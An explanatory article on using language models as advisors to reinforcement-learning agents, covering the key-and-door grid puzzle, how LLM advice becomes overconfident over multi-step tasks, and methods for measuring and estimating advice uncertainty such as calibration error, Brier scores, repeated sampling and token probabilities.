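# Language models as advisors to reinforcement-learning agents, and how to weight their advice by its uncertainty

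## From human trainers to language-model advisors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for some outcomes, and shifts towards the actions that led to more reward. This works well when rewards come often. When they are rare, the agent can go through most of its training without any sign of progress, so researchers have long tried to shorten the search with outside help. For years this help came from people, but since about 2023 much of it has come from large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text in reply to a written prompt. A language model used as an advisor suggests actions to the agent, ranks situations or assigns scores. It costs less than a human trainer and is available at any hour. But its advice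 is often wrong, and wrong advice often comes with high confidence, so much of the research concerns how to estimate the advisor's uncertainty and how far the agent should follow advice that may be bad.

### The key, the door and the goal

A small puzzle can illustrate most of the ideas. An agent in a walled grid has to fetch a key, open a locked door with it and walk to a goal square. It has five actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and open. The puzzle comes from MiniGrid, a library of simple grid worlds. The standard version, described on the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, formally has seven actions, but two are unused. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2024) used a similar puzzle, with the same five actions, to test advice weighted by its uncertainty.

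The state is the situation at one moment: where the agent is, which way it faces, where the key is or whether the agent carries it, and whether the door is open. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). After every action the environment returns a new state and a reward. In Door Key the reward is zero at every step except the one that reaches the goal, where it is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit). An episode that runs out of time has a total reward of zero.

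The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after each action and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, γ is 0.99 and the agent arrives on its 20th action. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82, and seen from the start of the episode it is worth 0.99¹⁹ × 0.82, or about 0.68. Picking up the key earns nothing by itself. It gets its value from the 0.82 that comes later, so the agent can only learn that keys matter if it sometimes gets all the way to the goal.

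At the start of training, that almost never happens. If the shortest solution takes twelve actions, an agent that chooses randomly among five actions at each step will produce that exact sequence about once in 244 million tries. The odds of reaching the goal are much better, because many longer routes also lead there, but they fall quickly as the grid grows.

The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and making several passes over that batch to adjust the policy. The adjustments make actions that turned out better than expected more likely and those that turned out worse less likely. PPO also clips the benefit of each adjustment, so a single batch gives little incentive to move an action's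 probability far (typically more than 20 percent) from its old value. If the agent never reached the goal during the batch, the rewards provide no basis for distinguishing good actions from bad ones.

Experiments show the effect clearly. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on Door Key for 3,000 episodes. By the end, the agents succeeded 99.8% of the time on the 5×5 grid but only 2.3% of the time on the 8×8 grid, which has identical rules. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a mean success rate below 1% on the 8×8 grid for every network size tried. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out and so for exploring, raised the best of those averages to 25.7%.

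More exploration therefore helps only to a limited extent. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, but on the 8×8 grid this did not help at any of the three strengths they tested. A hand-designed reward function with tuned bonuses raised the success rate to 100%. The agent lacked a small amount of knowledge that a person has after glancing at the grid.

### What human trainers gave, and what it cost

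The simplest way to pass on such knowledge is to watch the agent and approve or disapprove. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system in which a trainer presses one key for positive feedback and another for negative. The agent ignores the environment's reward. It learns a model of the trainer, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much approval action a will bring in state s, and it takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not sum discounted future feedback, since the trainer has already taken long-term consequences into account when pressing a key. When the trainer presses neither key, the model does not change, because the trainer may only have stopped paying attention.

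In Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. Knox and Stone therefore spread the feedback from each key press over the agent's recent actions, assuming that people respond between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after an event.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained them on Mountain Car, and at least a quarter of each group could not program. The Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game, when the best earlier method in the comparison cleared about 5. They learned faster, but methods that searched for a policy over thousands of games eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.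 On Mountain Car, the agents of the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than a well-tuned agent that learned alone.

Training an agent by hand can take little time. Knox and Stone told their Tetris trainers to expect around 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. Tetris suits this kind of teaching, though, because the agent makes less than one decision per second and plays usefully after a handful of games. Robot learning can require far more feedback. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models*, Chu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot arm for up to 200,000 steps and collected a verdict from a language model on every fourth step, for up to 50,000 verdicts per run. A person giving one verdict per second would need almost 14 hours for a single run, and Chu and colleagues ran two tasks three times each.

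According to Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Griffith and colleagues gave the key press a narrower meaning in 2013, treating it as a label that marks an action right or wrong. They used these labels to adjust the agent's action probabilities directly. This was the origin of policy shaping, which combines the agent's own action probabilities with those implied by the advice. One advantage is that the agent doesn't accumulate labels as it does rewards, so it gains nothing by repeating an action just to earn more praise. Labeling takes as much human time as giving TAMER's feedback, because someone still has to watch the agent and judge its actions one by one.

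Demonstrations require more from the trainer, who must be able to perform the task and spend time on every step of every demonstration. The agent records which action the trainer took in each state, then copies the behavior or infers a reward function that would explain it. Knox and Stone point out that some robots have too many moving parts for a simple set of controls, and that flying a helicopter takes an expert, whereas many more people can tell good flying from bad.

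With action advice, the trainer names the action to take. This gives the agent more information than approval does, but it demands more of the trainer, who may see that the agent did badly without being able to say what it should have done. Many early systems also required people to write their advice in a programming language. Later work often sets a budget, a cap on how many times the trainer may step in, which limits the trainer's effort in advance but leaves the problem of when to use the allotted advice.

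### When a language model takes the trainer's place

A human trainer can look at the screen, but a language model needs it described in words, so somebody has to write a program that turns each state into text. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's prompt for the key-and-door grid describes the coordinate system, numbers the actions, and then gives the current facts: the agent's position and direction, what lies directly ahead of it, where the key, door and goal are, whether the agent has the key, whether the door is open, and which part of the mission comes next. It ends with a request for only the number of the best action. It also includes a warning to judge left and right from the agent's point of view. A human trainer could confuse the two as well, but would probably notice after one wrong turn.

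In the robot version, Chu and colleagues' program describes how the gripper and the objects moved between two moments. As an extra step, the language model can then request the distances between named objects before it gives a verdict. All of this relies on a simulator that provides every object's coordinates, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments do not.

A second program, the parser, turns the reply back into something the agent can use. If the reply is an action, the parser looks up the matching command. But the agent can't tell from a single suggested action how close the runner-up was, and several methods need a probability for each option. Zhou, Hu and colleagues, in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, sent the same prompt several times and counted how often each answer came back. *Large Language Model Integration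 with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making in Autonomous Cyber Operations*, a 2025 study of network defense, describes an earlier system that queried the model once for every possible action, which becomes slow when there are many. The study reports that the system's developers proposed reading the model's logits (the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each next word) instead, which takes a single pass.

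The language model can also reply with a ranking, comparing two observations and picking the one that shows more progress, or with a score. Chu and colleagues' parser adds +1 to the environment's reward if the reply contains "good move", −1 if it contains "bad move", and 0 if it contains neither.

Sound advice can go wrong at each conversion, and some errors that look like bad judgment by the advisor come from poor documentation in the prompt. Wang and colleagues had language models write reward functions for MiniGrid tasks, and one of the two most common faults was misreading the interface, such as using the wrong number for an action. After they described all seven actions and every available field in the prompt, their automatic checks found no more invalid action numbers or undocumented fields.

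People still have to write the prompt and both programs, and the advisor may need training of its own. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from before the chatbot era, on 21,500 states of the larger of their two grids. An oracle program supplied the correct action for each state. Such a program is easy to write for a grid this size, but anyone who already had one for a harder task would have little need for an advisor.

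### Early results, and comparisons with people

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, were among the first to use a general-purpose language model as the trainer. They described each finished episode to GPT-3, asked whether it met the user's objective, and turned the answer into a reward of 0 or 1. In one test, the agent had to accept or reject proposed splits of a sum of money according to one person's sense of fairness, such as refusing anything under 30%. GPT-3 could label new splits accurately after a single example with a short explanation, but without the explanation its accuracy fell by about 32 points on average. Across all tasks, the agents matched the users' objectives 35% more accurately on average than agents trained with the baseline methods. However, most of the tasks were one-step games, and only the negotiation task had the agent act over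 many turns. For the one-step games, Kwon and colleagues collected GPT-3's answers in batches and reused them because live queries cost too much.

Chu and colleagues moved to longer tasks and live feedback. With feedback from Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, the robot arm learned to push buttons with a 70.3% success rate, compared with 41.6% without feedback, and to take an umbrella out of a stand with 68.7%, compared with 26.1%. Three runs per task is thin evidence, but the gaps are large. The experiment had no human trainer, so it shows that feedback from a weak language model beats no feedback, but not how it compares with feedback from a person.

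Few studies directly compare human and language-model feedback on the same task. *MINT* (2023) makes a clean comparison, in which GPT-3.5 worked on problems over several turns with feedback from either a person or GPT-4. It solved 32.7% of the problems with human feedback and 33.6% with GPT-4's. Human judges found GPT-4's feedback more helpful in 54.9% of cases, the human feedback more helpful in 8.8%, and the two about equal in the rest. But the learner was a language model reading comments in plain English. A reinforcement-learning agent gets a number or an action, and it needs thousands of them, so it tests a trainer's consistency differently.

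The best-documented comparisons for agents that learn from rewards compare language models with reward functions that people wrote in advance. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), agents trained on rewards derived from a language model's comparisons scored 89.93 on average, against 86.3 with human-designed rewards. The language model had extra training first for one of the task families. Wang and colleagues found a larger difference on the 8×8 Door Key grid, where human-designed rewards gave 100% success and rewards from a single language-model call gave 58.3%. The language-model result had a standard deviation of 47 points across runs, with many runs close to perfect, others close to useless, and few in between. Letting the model revise its reward function after short trial runs raised average success to 97.6%.

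A human trainer is not a fixed standard either. *Zero-Shot LLMs in Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2025) compares a language model's feedback with both ordinary and deliberately biased human feedback, on the grounds that personal preferences distort what trainers reward. Still, the kind of task probably matters more than the kind of trainer. *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?* (2025) reports that language models give high-quality feedback across diverse domains but have more difficulty with complex dynamics and continuous states and actions. The key-and-door grid, with five discrete actions and a state that can be described in a paragraph, is close to the easiest setting for an advisor.

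### Four uses of advice

The agent can use the parser's output in four ways, which require quite different things from the advisor.

| Use of advice | What the agent does | What it needs from the advisor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed into action choice | Combines the advised action probabilities with its own before it acts | A probability for every available action, immediately, at nearly every step | Shoaeinaeini and Harrison |
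| Imitated | Trains its policy to resemble the advisor's | A distribution over actions or skills for states the agent has visited; the answers can arrive after the episode | Zhou and colleagues |
| Turned into reward | Adds the advisor's judgment to the environment's reward, or learns from it alone | A verdict, score or ranking; the advisor need not know the right action | Kwon and colleagues |
| Requested only at some steps | Asks when a rule, the query gate, calls for it, and otherwise acts alone | Any of the above, on demand | Chu and colleagues, at every fourth step |

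The last row combines with any of the others, and Chu and colleagues' fixed interval is the crudest possible gate.

The effect of a wrong answer also depends on how the agent uses the advice. Suppose the advisor recommends "pick up" when the agent is still one square short of the key. If the agent mixes that advice into its choice of action and follows it, nothing happens. The next prompt is then the same, so the advisor will probably repeat the mistake until the agent's own policy happens to choose something else. If the agent imitates the advisor, the mistake stays in its policy until rewards from the environment correct it. If the advice is given as reward, the agent receives a little more for each useless attempt to pick up the key, which gives it a reason to stay where it is.

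## Why language models give overconfident advice in multi-step tasks

An advisor is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its success rate:

overconfidence = mean confidence − success rate.

If an advisor gives its suggested actions an average probability of 95% and 80% of them are right, it is overconfident by 15 points, the average probability minus the accuracy. A negative difference means underconfidence. Because the measure is an average, an advisor that is overconfident in hard states and underconfident in easy ones can score zero.

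In one state of a key-and-door grid, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's fine-tuned BERT advisor confidently told the agent to move forward into a wall. The entropy of its action probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, was only 23%. Even with their best uncertainty estimate, one wrong suggestion in five had an entropy below 50%. They were surprised that the agent earned slightly less in a 3×3 grid than in a 4×4 grid, although the advisor was more accurate in the smaller one (93% against 90%). They blame greater overconfidence in the 3×3 grid, but the evidence is mixed. A larger share of the wrong suggestions had low entropy there (one in four), yet the average gap between confidence and accuracy was slightly smaller, and each result comes from a single random seed.

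### How errors compound, and when they don't

If a task requires T correct steps and an advisor is right at each step with probability p, with independent errors, its advice is right throughout with probability pᵀ. At 90% accuracy per step, that is about 48% over 7 steps, 35% over 10 and 21% over 15. These lengths are realistic. In *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues, 2026), which used nearly the same puzzle, the best agent took about 7 steps to reach the goal in a 4×4 grid and 15 in an 8×8 grid.

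Overconfidence also compounds across steps. An advisor that is 97% confident and 90% accurate is overconfident by only 7 points on each step. But multiplying its confidences over seven steps gives an 81% chance of a perfect run, when the true chance is 48%.

The arithmetic depends on both assumptions, and the first is usually false in a grid, because an agent that turns the wrong way can turn back. If each wrong action sets the agent back by one step, it advances 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 steps per action, so a 7-step task takes 8.75 actions on average. With Door Key's reward formula and a limit of 100 steps, that lowers the reward only slightly, from 0.937 to about 0.921.

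If two of the seven steps run along the edge of a hole, and any wrong action there causes a fall that ends the episode, the chance of success is at most 0.9², or 81%. So the number of steps at which a mistake is final matters more than the length of the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, and sending an email to the wrong recipient, which may not be.

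A reversible mistake can still do harm if nothing corrects it, though. The problem is worse because the advisor's errors are not independent. It tends to repeat its answer in the same state, so an agent that follows it closely can keep turning left and right until time runs out.

Dependence between errors can also help. An advisor might misread the layout in one episode out of ten, get every step of that episode wrong, and always be right otherwise. It would be 90% accurate per step, and 90% of its episodes would succeed, however long they were. If no episode contained more than one mistake, the same accuracy per step would leave only 30% of seven-step episodes free of errors. The success rate over seven steps can therefore be anywhere from 30% to 90%, and it is 48% if errors are independent.

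### How training produces confident guesses

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, teaches it to predict the next word and tends to produce reasonable probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the training penalty, which grows as the probability the model gave to the actual text falls. If the model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the penalty, so training would tend to correct them.

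But a model with reasonable probabilities can still make many false statements. Pretraining teaches a model to produce text that resembles its training text, and an invented birthday has the same form as a real one. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Most tests reward guessing because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so developers who optimize for such tests will get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining.

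Prompts for advisors can have the same flaw. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's prompt, for example, accepts only an action number, so the advisor can't answer that it doesn't know.

Training after pretraining often distorts a model's probabilities. Developers usually fine-tune the model on example answers and human ratings, or use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which this training significantly degraded calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that calibration can worsen even while accuracy improves.

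In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems. During training, its mean confidence on a competition exam rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

Ma and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to a reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The model gains by moving probability onto an answer that works and never gains by keeping some on the alternatives. Their proof that the best possible policy puts all its probability on a single answer slightly overstates the result, because a policy that spread it over several correct answers would score just as well. But the reward still does nothing to preserve doubt, and the concentrated probabilities that the model learns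 on training problems can carry over to new problems that it gets wrong.

The overconfidence comes from rewarding correctness alone, which reinforcement learning doesn't have to do. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards on small models. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident models, while rewards that also penalized the squared gap between confidence and outcome produced well-calibrated ones.

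The type of fine-tuning also affects how reliable a model's confidence is. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, cut the average calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034. Reinforcement learning and training on preferences between answers both made the model's confidence less reliable.

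The BERT advisors in the grid should therefore be well calibrated, since their developers used supervised fine-tuning. However, Xie and colleagues expect good calibration only when the training data are representative of the task, and an agent that is still learning soon moves into states that the data don't represent.

### Drift into unfamiliar states

An expert's demonstrations mostly contain sensible situations, such as standing in front of the door with the key in hand. After one mistake, the agent may be in a situation the expert would never reach. An advisor that learned from the expert has no examples of such situations, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which can take the agent even further from the situations in the demonstrations.

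Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, based on an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. Let every action have a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over T steps. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

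J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound has two factors of T because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and after that mistake it may incur the full cost at each of up to T remaining steps. With ε = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 1 over 10 steps and at most 4 over 20, so doubling the length quadruples the bound.

This bound describes the worst case. Some problems come close to it, so it cannot be improved without further assumptions, but on many tasks the extra cost is much smaller. For an advisor with 90% accuracy on a 10-step task, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, which is the highest total cost any policy could incur.

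A second bound from Ross and colleagues is tighter when mistakes are recoverable. Suppose ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits, and a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert can undo any mistake in two steps, u is about 2, and with ε = 0.01 the bound over 20 steps is 0.4 instead of 4. If a mistake can drop the agent into a hole, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. The tighter bound therefore requires both recoverable mistakes and an error rate measured in the states where the learner will actually need to choose.

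The two grid studies collected their training data differently. Bhatta and colleagues used shortest routes from a planning program, which is close to what the first bound assumes. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison sometimes made the agent take a random action during data collection, then kept only the states in which it had followed the oracle program. Their training data therefore included some correct ways back from unusual positions.

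Overconfidence can go unnoticed when an advisor's accuracy is high. Bhatta and colleagues report that their advisor matched the planner in 99.17% of states, but that without their uncertainty method its confidence and accuracy differed by 0.33 on average. An advisor that is right 99.17% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.0083 on average, so either nearly all of the 0.33 gap was underconfidence or the two figures describe different sets of states. In both cases, the 99.17% doesn't measure how confident the advisor was when it was wrong.

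General-purpose models don't learn from one expert's routes, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But Kalai and colleagues also list prompts unlike the training data as a source of error, and an agent produces many such prompts early in its training because it moves almost at random. The advice is probably least reliable during this period, when the agent also knows too little to overrule it.

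### Confidence in a step and confidence in the whole task

Even an advisor with perfect confidence in each step would not give the agent the probability of finishing the task. Lin and colleagues define the two properties separately. Let Yₜ be 1 if step t succeeds and cₜ the confidence in that step. Step-level calibration means

Pr(Yₜ = 1 | cₜ = p) = p,

so that of all the steps with a confidence of 80%, 80% succeed. Now let Y be 1 if the whole task succeeds, and let R̂(hₜ) be an estimate of the chance of this, based on the history hₜ up to step t. Trajectory-level calibration means

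Pr(Y = 1 | R̂(hₜ) = r) = r

for every checkpoint t separately. It has to hold at each checkpoint because otherwise underconfidence early in the task could cancel out overconfidence later.

Confidences that are calibrated for each step don't always multiply to a calibrated confidence for the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the same toss of a fair coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidences are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

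For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each have a 90% chance of success and their outcomes have correlation ρ, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 raises it from 81% to 85.5%. For any number of steps, the exact probability that all succeed is the product of each step's probability of success given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Step-level calibration doesn't give those conditional probabilities.

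The argument assumes that no later action can repair a failed step, so it doesn't cover an agent that goes back for a key it missed. One could instead count a step as successful if the task can still be completed after it. This removes the problem with the product, but nobody can observe whether a step was successful in this sense while the task is running.

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. A step was more likely to succeed when no earlier step had failed, and beyond the first few steps, the product of the average success rates was lower than the actual share of runs without a failure. Multiplying per-step success rates should therefore underestimate how often such a system avoids failure. If the product of its stated confidences is far too high, this dependence can't be the explanation, and the stated confidences themselves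 are suspect.

A model's advice can depend on its own earlier output. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when that answer was visible. It also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. These were single factual questions, but an advisor whose prompt includes its past suggestions may well stick to them in the same way. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's prompt avoids this by describing only the current state.

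Step-level calibration is more relevant when an agent is deciding how much weight to give the next suggestion, but the agent needs trajectory-level calibration to decide whether to abandon an episode.

### Two tests on long tasks

Two experiments from 2026 measured how well language models predict success over a whole task. The models chose every action themselves instead of advising a separate agent that could overrule them and learn from the rewards. We therefore can't use the size of their overconfidence to estimate how overconfident an advisor in a grid will be, but some of the patterns are relevant.

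In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models of the time on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software problems that often require changes to several files. A separate copy of the same model estimated each attempt's probability of success before it began, at three points during it, and after it ended. Before the attempt, the copy had access only to the problem and the existing code. Afterwards, it had access to the proposed solution. In another version, the copy had to look for bugs before giving its final estimate. The table gives the overconfidence in percentage points.

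| Model | Tasks solved | Before the attempt | After an ordinary review | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 | +39 | +26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 | +55 | +40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 | +34 | +20 |

After an ordinary review, the average predictions were 73%, 77% and 61%. The estimates did little to separate successes from failures. Seeing the solution didn't clearly help. In one case, a copy correctly identified the main risk beforehand, then raised its estimate from 45% to 82% after reading a plausible but wrong solution.

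The models were not overconfident at every point. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. But the estimate fell by similar amounts on tasks it later solved and tasks it didn't, so the drop was almost useless for predicting failure.

The reviewing copy is the closest thing here to an advisor, because it judged another copy's work. An advisor that scores an agent's moves could overrate a sensible-looking move just as easily. Asking it to look for faults first is a simple precaution, although for GPT-5.2-Codex this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount. The three models have since been superseded, and a model that solved most of these tasks would have less room to overestimate its success rate.

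Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied models that search the web to answer hard questions. Five open models attempted questions from three benchmarks, eight times each, and stated their confidence at every step. Only 31% of the attempts succeeded, but the models' mean confidence was 77% halfway through and still 65% at the end.

The confidence became much more informative at the end of an attempt. In random pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, the final confidence was higher for the successful one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Halfway through, no uncertainty measure computable from a single attempt exceeded 60%.

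Li and colleagues attribute this to models changing their approach. On one benchmark, 87% of attempts contained at least one explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. A model's confidence in an approach it later drops has little to do with its final answer. On command-line tasks, where actions can alter files and so limit later steps, the models changed approach less often and the halfway figure was between 66% and 78%. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so this supports the explanation without proving it.

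The agent can undo most moves in the key-and-door grid, so they are more like web searches than changes to files. If the same pattern holds for advisors, low confidence early in an episode is a poor reason to give up on the episode, and the agent should use each confidence value to judge only the action it came with.

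## Estimating how uncertain a piece of advice is

To judge suggestions separately, the agent needs a number for how uncertain each one is. The methods for getting this number depend on how much access researchers have to the advisor. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet often return only text, though some also return the probability of each word. If a model's weights can be downloaded, researchers can also alter the network while it runs. More access allows more methods, though the additional methods are not always more accurate.

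### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers test an uncertainty estimate on suggestions that they already know to be right or wrong. Let cᵢ be the confidence in suggestion i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the suggestion was right and 0 if it was wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the n suggestions into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

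ECE = Σ (bin size / n) × |mean confidence in the bin − accuracy in the bin|.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap for single suggestions:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Zero is the best score for both. If a suggestion has a true chance p of being right and the model states confidence c, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². This is lowest when c = p, so exaggerating confidence never improves the expected score.

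AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right suggestion has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

Suppose advisors A and B each make ten suggestions, of which eight are right. A states 80% confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help the agent identify the two wrong suggestions. B states 60% for its right suggestions and 50% for its wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, and an agent that ignored everything below 55% would avoid both mistakes. But B's ECE is 0.42, and its Brier score is worse than A's (0.178 against 0.16). A developer could fix B's calibration by relabeling its two confidence levels, but relabeling wouldn't help A because all its suggestions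 have the same confidence. Discrimination therefore matters more when the agent only has to accept or reject advice, though calibration matters too when the agent uses the stated confidence directly as a weight.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all ten of B's suggestions shared one bin, its ECE would fall from 0.42 to 0.22. Partly for this reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by the Brier score instead.

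All these measures require knowing the right answers, which are hard to get outside small grids because an episode's result doesn't show which steps were right.

### Stated confidence

The method that needs the least compute is to ask the language model for an action and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the action is right. This takes one call and works through any interface.

The quality of stated probabilities varies a lot between models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The best Brier score was 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking one of the four options at random and always stating 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one of the two models that scored 0.103, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. It would have scored about 0.143 if it had stated 82.7% every time,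 so its stated probabilities did help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and nearly all of its stated probabilities were near 25% or above 80%.

Later models still differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but about 82% of them were correct. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

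A poorly calibrated advisor can still have some discrimination, as advisor B does. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to settle.

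Stated confidence is also coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models without a reasoning mode gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, and that stated confidence changed too little with task difficulty. Round numbers produce ties, and the agent cannot rank tied pieces of advice. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) found that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test.

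Finally, a single confidence number covers only one action. If the advisor assigns 70% to "move forward", the developer still has to decide how to divide the other 30% among the four remaining actions.

### Repeated sampling

The agent can also send the same prompt K times and count the answers, as Zhou and colleagues did. If seven of ten replies are "forward", two are "left" and one is "pick up", the estimated probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the confidence in "forward" is 0.7. This works through a closed interface as long as the model picks its words with some randomness. The amount of randomness is usually adjustable, and lowering it makes the replies agree more without improving the advice.

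Each suggestion requires K calls to the language model, one per sample. With eight samples, each robot-arm run that collected 50,000 verdicts would have needed 400,000 calls. Reasoning models require even more computation because they write a long chain of thought for every sample.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement among replies in three open reasoning models on 17 sets of exam-style questions. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence over the replies that gave the most common answer. The combined score is the plain average of agreement and stated confidence. The table gives AUROC in percent.

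| Method | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Agreement | 2 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Agreement | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Combined | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Combined | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

Combining agreement between samples with the model's stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. With two samples, agreement can only be 50% or 100%, so stated confidence probably helps by breaking the many ties. For an advisor behind a closed interface, combining the two looks like the best use of a small sampling budget, although the tests used exam questions, which are quite different from choosing moves in a grid.

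### Token probabilities and entropy

If the interface returns token probabilities and the prompt numbers the actions, the parser can read the probability of each action number from one reply, rescale the five values to sum to 1, and take the largest as the confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that closed interfaces often withhold these probabilities. Exceptions include GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the two closed models that Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) could include in their experiments for *Agentic Confidence Calibration*.

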